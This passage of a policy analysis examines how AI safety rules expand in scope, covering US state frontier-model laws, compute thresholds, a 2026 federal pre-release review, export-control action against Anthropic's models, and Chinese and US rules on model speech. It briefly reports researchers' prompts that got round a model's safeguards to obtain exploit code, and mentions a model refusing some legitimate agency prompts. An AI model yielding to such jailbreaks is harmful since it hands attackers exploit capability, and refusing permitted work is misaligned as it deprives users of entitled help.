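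The Office of Emergency Services has one narrow rulemaking power over scope, which is to designate federal laws, rules or guidance documents as equivalent to the state's incident-reporting duties. If a developer then chooses to follow the federal version, failing to meet it violates California law. Federal officials could later make that guidance stricter, and the state would enforce the stricter version. But the developer can withdraw its choice at any time, so it is unlikely to be stuck with rules it doesn't want.

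SB 53 requires judges to interpret it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", a common provision in California laws. Judges cannot use this provision to lower the law's threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, but it could affect how they interpret less precise terms, such as what counts as a "materially" misleading statement about risk.

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. They must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security first, but the law does not limit what the recipient does with a report. The Commerce Department, for example, could respond to a report about a dangerous model with an export-control letter, a power that California lacks. This resembles the reuse of bank reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, though on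 a tiny scale so far. SB 53 does not authorise the same sharing for developers' summaries of internal-use risks.

Supporters of disclosure laws sometimes present them as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes transparency as a way to build the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need. Collecting information before deciding on stricter rules is sensible, but it also makes those rules easier to adopt, as Volokh's account predicts.

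California may soon consider giving officials a power that SB 53 withheld. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments, including a new definition of the critical safety incidents that developers must report. The current definition is so narrow that a foreign government could steal a model's weights without triggering a report, because three of its four categories apply only after physical harm or more than $1 billion in damage has occurred.

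In response to the order, the Institute for Law & AI recommends broadening the definition of a reportable incident and letting the Office of Emergency Services add further categories by regulation. It also recommends powers to compel testimony and examine a developer's systems. If legislators agree, they will have openly voted for these powers, but later additions to the list of incidents will not need a vote. The case for flexibility is fairly strong, since few people in 2025 expected hundreds of agents to attack another company. But a duty to report more kinds of incident is much less intrusive than a power to inspect systems, and legislators could let the office expand only the reporting duty by regulation.

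### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, as Ball noted at the time. After negotiations with Governor Hochul, legislators replaced most of it with a text close to SB 53, which dropped the ban. Two state legislatures have therefore passed bills that could have stopped a release, but neither ban took effect, which counts against the expectation that AI rules only get stricter.

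Unlike SB 53, the amended RAISE Act provides for an oversight office devoted to large developers, housed in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations to carry out the act. It cannot change the statute's definition of a frontier model, but it can add detail to what developers must report. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that the state could use an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential safety reports to other states. Reports that a company filed with one office could then reach many others without a vote by any legislature.

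Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that closely mirrors the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same list of catastrophic risks. The state's emergency management agency can recommend changes but not make them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check that it is following its own framework and the law's other requirements. This is less intrusive than testing by officials because the auditors are private firms.

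The clause with the most room to grow is a filing requirement in the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under this clause, from January 2027 no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement includes details such as addresses, owners and contacts, but it must also contain "all the information required by the Agency". The agency estimates its own costs and divides them among the developers, so it may depend less on legislators for money than most regulators do.

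On paper, the requirement to file a statement comes close to licensing, and it applies to development as well as release. But the agency has no stated grounds for refusing a statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a developer with revenue of more than $500 million. Two short amendments, one raising the penalty and one letting the agency reject inadequate statements, would turn the filing requirement into prior approval.

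Regulation under the three state laws has grown more through new provisions than through reinterpretation of existing ones. California required disclosure, New York added an office and Illinois added audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that together the laws move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. It seems right about the direction but seems to overstate how far the laws go, since no state can order a recall or designate a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

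Developers usually sell one model nationwide, so the strictest state can set the terms for every state. States also copy one another, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) stresses that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. Even so, legislators in all three states voted for the laws their states now have.

### How a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

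All three states use a threshold of 10^26 operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same figure. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the states still use its figure even though the technology has advanced.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today will take this many in *t* years:

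10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

The same capability would need only 10^25 operations when 6^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 2.303 ÷ 1.792 ≈ 1.29 years, or between 15 and 16 months. After two years it would need about 2.8 × 10^24.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in December 2026 that took slightly more than 10^26 operations to train and could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 would cover it. By about March 2028, another developer could produce an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, and none of the three state laws would cover it. The EU's presumption would barely cover that model and would soon miss others like it, though the Commission could still designate them.

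As developers spend more on computation, more companies cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company well behind the leaders that trains its models with 2 × 10^25 operations and triples the amount each year would reach it in about a year and a half (solving 3^*t* = 5 for *t* in years). The law would then treat the company as a frontier developer, even though the leaders may have tripled their own computation too, leaving it no closer to the frontier.

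Whether the law has become too broad depends on what legislators are worried about. If the company has kept up with the best methods, its 10^26 operations will achieve what would take about 1.4 × 10^27 today. A model that can design a pathogen is dangerous even if rival models are better at it, so the law should cover the company if legislators are worried about dangerous capabilities. If they want to monitor only the leading developers, it covers too many companies.

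SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk concerns what a model can do, but the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations are meant to keep the law focused on frontier models. As training runs grow, the department could therefore recommend a higher threshold just as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop. The EU's act has a similar problem, because it measures high-impact capabilities against those of the most advanced models.

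Inflation mostly broadened the $10,000 bank-reporting rule by bringing more ordinary transactions over the threshold. A compute threshold, by contrast, can become both too broad and too narrow in the same year. Ball reports that critics of SB 1047 said it could capture routine development and also miss smaller models with dangerous capabilities.

### Is 10^25 too low?

A draft federal safety bill circulating in Congress in October 2026 set a threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attributed the draft to Anthropic. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

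David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the proposed threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models.

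Four days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the progress of the company's models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reported that at almost the same time Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, many of them far less, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cited Kaplan's post for the same figure and noted that it includes training done after a model's initial training, which SB 53 also counts. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models.

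If McCandlish is right, a threshold of 10^27 would exempt the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect, but also most recent models from Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers. Even 10^26 would miss many of those models. The disclosure suits Anthropic, which would prefer the lower threshold if it did write the draft, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. It also shows a practical weakness of all compute thresholds. Outsiders' estimates of these totals had been wrong, so they could not have checked whether a model was covered.

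Sacks still has a point about start-ups. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The price will probably fall, so "eventually" is fair. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the leaders and the start-ups are closer together in computation than most people assumed. If so, legislators have a harder problem, because no single threshold will cover only the leaders.

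SB 53 deals with much of this by reserving its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations only has to publish a basic report on each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes going further by regulating large developers as companies rather than models by their characteristics. It warns that letting a regulator update the criteria for models might also prove difficult.

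The table lists the main clauses whose scope can change without a new vote. The last column shows the highest of the five degrees of influence that officials could reach under each clause as currently written.

| Law | Movable clause | Who moves it | Highest degree of influence reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The 10^25 presumption and the criteria for designating models | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects to an amendment | Testing, with orders to reduce risks |
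| EU AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate" grounds for withdrawal or recall | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Conditions on access, up to complete withdrawal |
| EU AI Act | The meaning of "serious incident" | The Commission, through guidelines | Reporting |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The computing threshold, from 2027 | A new state body, by regulation | Conditions on access, through a court order against a release |
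| SB 53 | The safety framework that a developer must follow | The developer, perhaps under pressure | Reporting |
| SB 53 | The list of equivalent federal reporting rules | The Office of Emergency Services, for developers that opt in | Reporting |
| RAISE Act | Regulations on what developers must disclose | The oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Reporting |
| Illinois law | The contents of the disclosure statement, and the fee | The state's emergency management agency | Reporting, alongside private audits from 2028 |

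## What happened when the United States set up a voluntary review in 2026?

None of the three state laws on frontier models lets an official block a release. Yet within two weeks in June 2026, two leading American developers withheld their newest models from the public because the federal government had told or asked them to. President Trump had signed the order for a voluntary review at the start of that month. The episode is the fullest test so far of whether a mild AI safety measure leads to a stronger one.

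### From testing agreements to an executive order

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers that had signed up for CAISI's pre-release tests by the time of the order, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The companies still decided when to release a model and who could use it first.

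In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon previewed a similar model to a group it had chosen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, raised the idea of licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines, but the technology industry and other White House officials resisted.

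The White House settled on something milder and planned a signing ceremony for 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that it cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a worry within the industry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the president had urged him to make testing mandatory.

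The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one, but they thought cancelling it was riskier, because officials would still deal with the companies through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. After a serious AI-enabled attack, officials would then have to improvise under great political pressure.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The main change cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models to examine at any time with 90-day reviews and about two with 30-day reviews.

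Under the White House's published text, a developer may ask whether a model it is still building meets the National Security Agency's classified threshold for "covered frontier models". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Federal agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the benchmark and set up the rest of the review.

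The 30 days run until the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a long partner stage could delay public release as much as a licence would, despite the disclaimer of licensing in section 3(c).

According to the CSIS briefing, there was little reason to expect the order to change how developers dealt with the government. The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

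### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic said that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards.

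Commerce's private notice was what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Just Security notes that such letters often come before broader, public restrictions. The letters normally concern specific counterparties, but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

It also covered foreigners inside the United States, through the idea of a "deemed export". As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the export regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, a firm that shows a controlled design to a Brazilian employee in Texas is treated as exporting it to Brazil. Commerce applied the same idea to model access, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian student in Boston ask Fable a question. Whether answering a question "releases" any technology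 is disputed.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Spencer Fane. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

### Why did Commerce act?

Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests, and that all eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more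 than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in the letter. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The regulation he cited covers that risk, but it does not explain why a user in Canada or Japan needed a licence. The Harvard essay points out that Lutnick also did not specify which military uses the models made possible.

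It is also unclear what happened just before the letter. Ball (2026) writes in *Leviathan Waking* that officials first demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable and that the company did not. He says repeatedly that he does not know who asked, how specific they were or why Anthropic refused.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job.

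Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce does not need their agreement to tell a company that it must apply for one. Imposing the restriction therefore required fewer departments to agree than granting an exception to it would have. Members of the House had asked, in a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute sets out for controls on emerging technology. Kessler answered that an is-informed letter required no such review.

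### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep these commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

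Anthropic said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the company conceded under pressure.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A restriction on who could use Fable thus led to a change in how it behaved for everyone. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Commerce sent its letter.

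Lutnick's public explanation was vaguer. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote on X about working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That could mean anything from better security to something more political.

### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic's models were offline, the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI did not receive a licensing letter, as far as anyone has disclosed.

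On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026). Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean little more than sending a list. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

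OpenAI did not want this. Altman posted that it was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

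The practice seemed to be spreading by mid-July. Two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies would get early access to future frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's story, also reports a White House official's denial that the government approves releases. Both statements could be literally true, since choosing the early users is different from approving the public launch, but the denial is harder to reconcile with the go-ahead of 8 July.

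### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around its deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this to reporters two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to read the text. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that officials would show the details only to those companies. Some participants were still discussing another meeting to settle the details, so the text may not have been final. The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together, with no single official in charge. Five Democratic senators had already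 written to ask what standards the government was using.

Part of the framework leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to models whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is understandable while open models are less capable than the best closed ones, but it is odd as a permanent safety rule. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. If open models catch up, officials will have to widen the framework or accept that it misses some of the most dangerous systems.

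In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller companies and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the briefings, and that the coalition argued secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. The capture theory would predict that large companies benefit, although there is no evidence that they asked for secrecy. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

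Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the National Security Agency designated a model released between September and December, how long officials had it or whether they asked for changes, unless someone discloses this. A quick launch might mean that officials had no objection or that they never looked. The separate White House accord on outside auditors does not solve this problem, because private audits do not reveal what the government's review requires.

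### Was it scope creep?

The June letter looks like scope creep in what it covered and how far it went, but it relied on a legal power separate from the order. The GPT-5.6 preview is therefore a better test of what happened to the order.

The order's stated purpose was cybersecurity, which was also the reason officials gave for limiting GPT-5.6. The order also envisaged trusted partners, so it allowed a staged release. But developers and officials were supposed to choose those partners together under a voluntary framework. In June that framework did not yet exist, and according to Altman, officials were approving each customer. Within a month, officials had moved from testing to something close to prior approval by making a request, without changing the order's text.

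The case for scope creep in degree is therefore fairly strong, but it depends on whether OpenAI could have refused. A company might accept a short delay because it wants good relations with the government or shares its worry about hackers. But OpenAI very likely also considered what had happened to its main competitor two weeks earlier.

The test cannot be applied to the August framework because nobody outside the briefings can compare the framework with the order. Leaked details suggest that it covers a narrower range of models than many people feared, because it exempts open models.

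### The case for calling it de facto licensing

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball argued that it would really set up involuntary licensing. He repeated the argument on 26 June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), adding that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence. Ball thinks the arrangement was worse in this respect than ordinary licensing, where applicants at least know what they have to do.

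Ball's essay of 26 June criticised a restriction on a product of OpenAI, his future employer. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) had announced on 18 June that he would start on 6 July, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would help to shape the company's policy on frontier AI. His interest is a reason for caution about the essay, but he had made the diagnosis before the job was announced, and others without the same interest agree with him.

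One of them, Adam Conner, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. His reason is that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner's think tank is on the left and Ball has worked in the Trump White House, so the complaint is not simply partisan. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

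The term fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI waited even though it had received only a request. Anthropic had received a formal demand to obtain a licence, which was binding unless a court set it aside.

The best evidence for the diagnosis is Kessler's testimony at the July hearing. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. He came close to saying officially that the government could use export controls to enforce the voluntary review. But he testified a month after the letter, and his answer does not prove that officials had this connection in mind when they sent it.

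### Did the order make any difference?

Another reading is that Commerce would have acted even without the executive order. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible, though the facts were still unclear. The two grounds that Mayer Brown identifies in the letter come from the Act and the export regulations, not from the executive order.

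Officials had also thought of applying export controls to AI long before the voluntary review. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, partly because the rule would have "stifled American innovation". A government that wanted to restrict Fable could therefore have found a legal theory without any review.

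This is a good argument about the letter but a weaker one about what followed. OpenAI linked its preview to the administration's work on the order's framework, and officials made the request while they were building that framework. The order may have had a good deal to do with OpenAI's 12 days of limited release, even if it had little to do with Anthropic's 18 days offline.

Both sides of the May argument can cite the events of June as support. Sacks had worried that a voluntary review would become mandatory, and within weeks it appeared to. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that officials without a settled process would overreach, and when the Amazon report arrived, the order was ten days old and its process had not yet been written. Officials would still have had the export power if the order had been cancelled for good, but signing it earlier, with the framework ready, might have given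 them a milder option.

### Was it a reasonable response to a real danger?

Some commentators take the security concern more seriously. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, writes that the controls may reflect a legitimate cybersecurity worry or may be a misguided and disproportionate response. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials are left with blunt tools when a problem appears because there is no trusted way to evaluate models. On this view, the emergency power worked as it should, because the government lifted the restriction once it was satisfied.

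The models were powerful. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable runs on the same underlying model. An official who learned of a way around Fable's safeguards could not know in the first hours how much it would let people do.

GPT-5.5 could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable to do, yet it stayed on sale, which weakens the case for the restriction. If that capability was the danger, restricting one company's models would hardly have reduced it. Commerce may have feared that a worse jailbreak would follow, but it did not say so. Some observers suspected that Anthropic was a target because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, and no public evidence confirms this or rules it out.

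Eighteen days can also be a long time for an AI developer. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers earn most of their return in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, 18 days is a fifth of it. Customers who had built products on Fable lost them without warning. The restriction put little burden on the government, which could therefore use it again, and Commerce has kept the right to do so.

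### What evidence would settle it?

The three explanations are partly compatible. The 2018 statute explains how Commerce could act, a security scare may explain why it acted that week, and de facto licensing describes how OpenAI behaved afterwards. But they lead to different expectations about the evidence that is still missing.

| Missing evidence | If it is de facto licensing | If export power was used independently | If it was a real emergency |
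|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's assessment of Fable before 12 June | Thin, or equally true of rival models | Focused on foreign military users | Identifies a danger that other models did not pose |
| Officials' messages to OpenAI in June | Refer to what happened to Anthropic | Do not mention export controls | Name a specific risk in GPT-5.6 |
| The text of the August framework | Makes release depend on officials' consent | Keeps the review separate from export controls | Sets security criteria and firm deadlines |
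| The response when a developer skips the review | Officials restrict the model for that reason | Officials act only on a particular export risk | Officials act only if they find a serious flaw |

Congress could obtain the first two by requesting documents, and the White House could publish the framework at any time. The clearest evidence would come from a developer skipping the review, but that may never happen. If every company takes part, officials can call the system voluntary, and critics will say that companies were afraid to refuse.

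## Can safety powers be used to steer what models say and whom they serve?

A government can influence a model's answers and its developer's choice of customers through regulation, its own purchasing, or threats to use powers it holds for other reasons. China uses regulation, with a single registration that covers both physical safety and political speech. The US government has mostly used purchasing and threats. Britain, which has moved to apply a social media law to chatbots, is the only one of the three whose power comes from a law that was mainly about safety.

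### China's single registration

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article bans content that promotes terrorism and forbids providers to endanger people's physical or mental health.

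Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Officials treat the filing as a condition of launch, so it works as prior approval. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China.

In February 2024, a standards committee set out how to do the assessment in a document called TC260-003, which lists 31 risks in five categories.

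| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subverting the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, exposing private information |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate answers in medicine or critical infrastructure |

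For the main test, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third uses at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them.

The third test matters most for political speech. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company has to train its model to give answers that officials will accept and can't pass by making it refuse to discuss politics. The standard also requires reviewers to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

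The same assessment covers both political and physical risks, so an outsider who learns that a filing failed cannot tell which kind of risk was responsible. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing large companies' models directly, and that many of their questions were about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

This is the highest of the five degrees of influence, but it isn't scope creep, because the political purpose was in the text from the start and the state already had the power. A 2018 rule required security assessments from online services that could influence public opinion, and 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms created the filing system that Article 17 uses. China is therefore an example of how a combined system works, but not evidence that a safety law turns into censorship.

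If anything, Chinese officials have added safety to a system for controlling speech. TC260-003 tells providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025, two months after rules on labelling AI-generated content. In December the regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, covering emotional dependence and suicide as well as political content. An amended Cybersecurity Law with a clause on AI took effect in January 2026. Many of these additions could protect people, but they also give more work and more information to an office that decides what models may say about the government.

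### The order against "woke AI"

The July 2025 US order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour ideological dogmas. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

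The order names only one dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion, so its neutrality requirement mainly targets one side. Its examples include an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers. That was a real fault, and a buyer is entitled to avoid it. But "ideological" is much harder to define than "historically inaccurate", and an agency has to decide which answers count as ideological.

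The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued guidance in December 2025. It requires vendors to provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system and its limits, user instructions, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results, details of how the developer trained the model, or details of any changes a reseller made. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

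Most of these requirements concern disclosure. Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance sets no pass rate for political answers, and the order discourages agencies from demanding model weights. But contracts must require compliance, and a vendor that fails to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

A purchasing rule can affect other customers if the developer sells everyone the same model. Training, testing and maintaining a separate version costs money. American software companies faced a similar choice under the encryption export rules, and many sold the version with weaker encryption everywhere. A developer that expects federal buyers to object to an answer may likewise change it for everyone.

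Developers of language models do have cheaper options, such as changing the standing instructions a model receives for one customer or training a government version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), national security agencies used dedicated Anthropic models called Claude Gov, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Anthropic could afford two versions, but a smaller developer might not be able to.

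Any wider effect would be hard to detect, because developers adjust political answers for many reasons. The White House relied on the government's position as a customer, not on an AI safety mandate, and the order states that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

### The Pentagon's demand

In February 2026, a dispute over purchasing terms led the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to threaten Anthropic. The Pentagon had been using Claude under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance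 law did not account for what AI could do.

The two sides had worked together fairly well until then. While the restrictions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. That would imply the government could not do without Claude, which conflicts with treating Anthropic as too dangerous to use.

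Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth's ban went far beyond choosing another supplier, since a company that made boots for the army would have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

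More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the measures, if left in place, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

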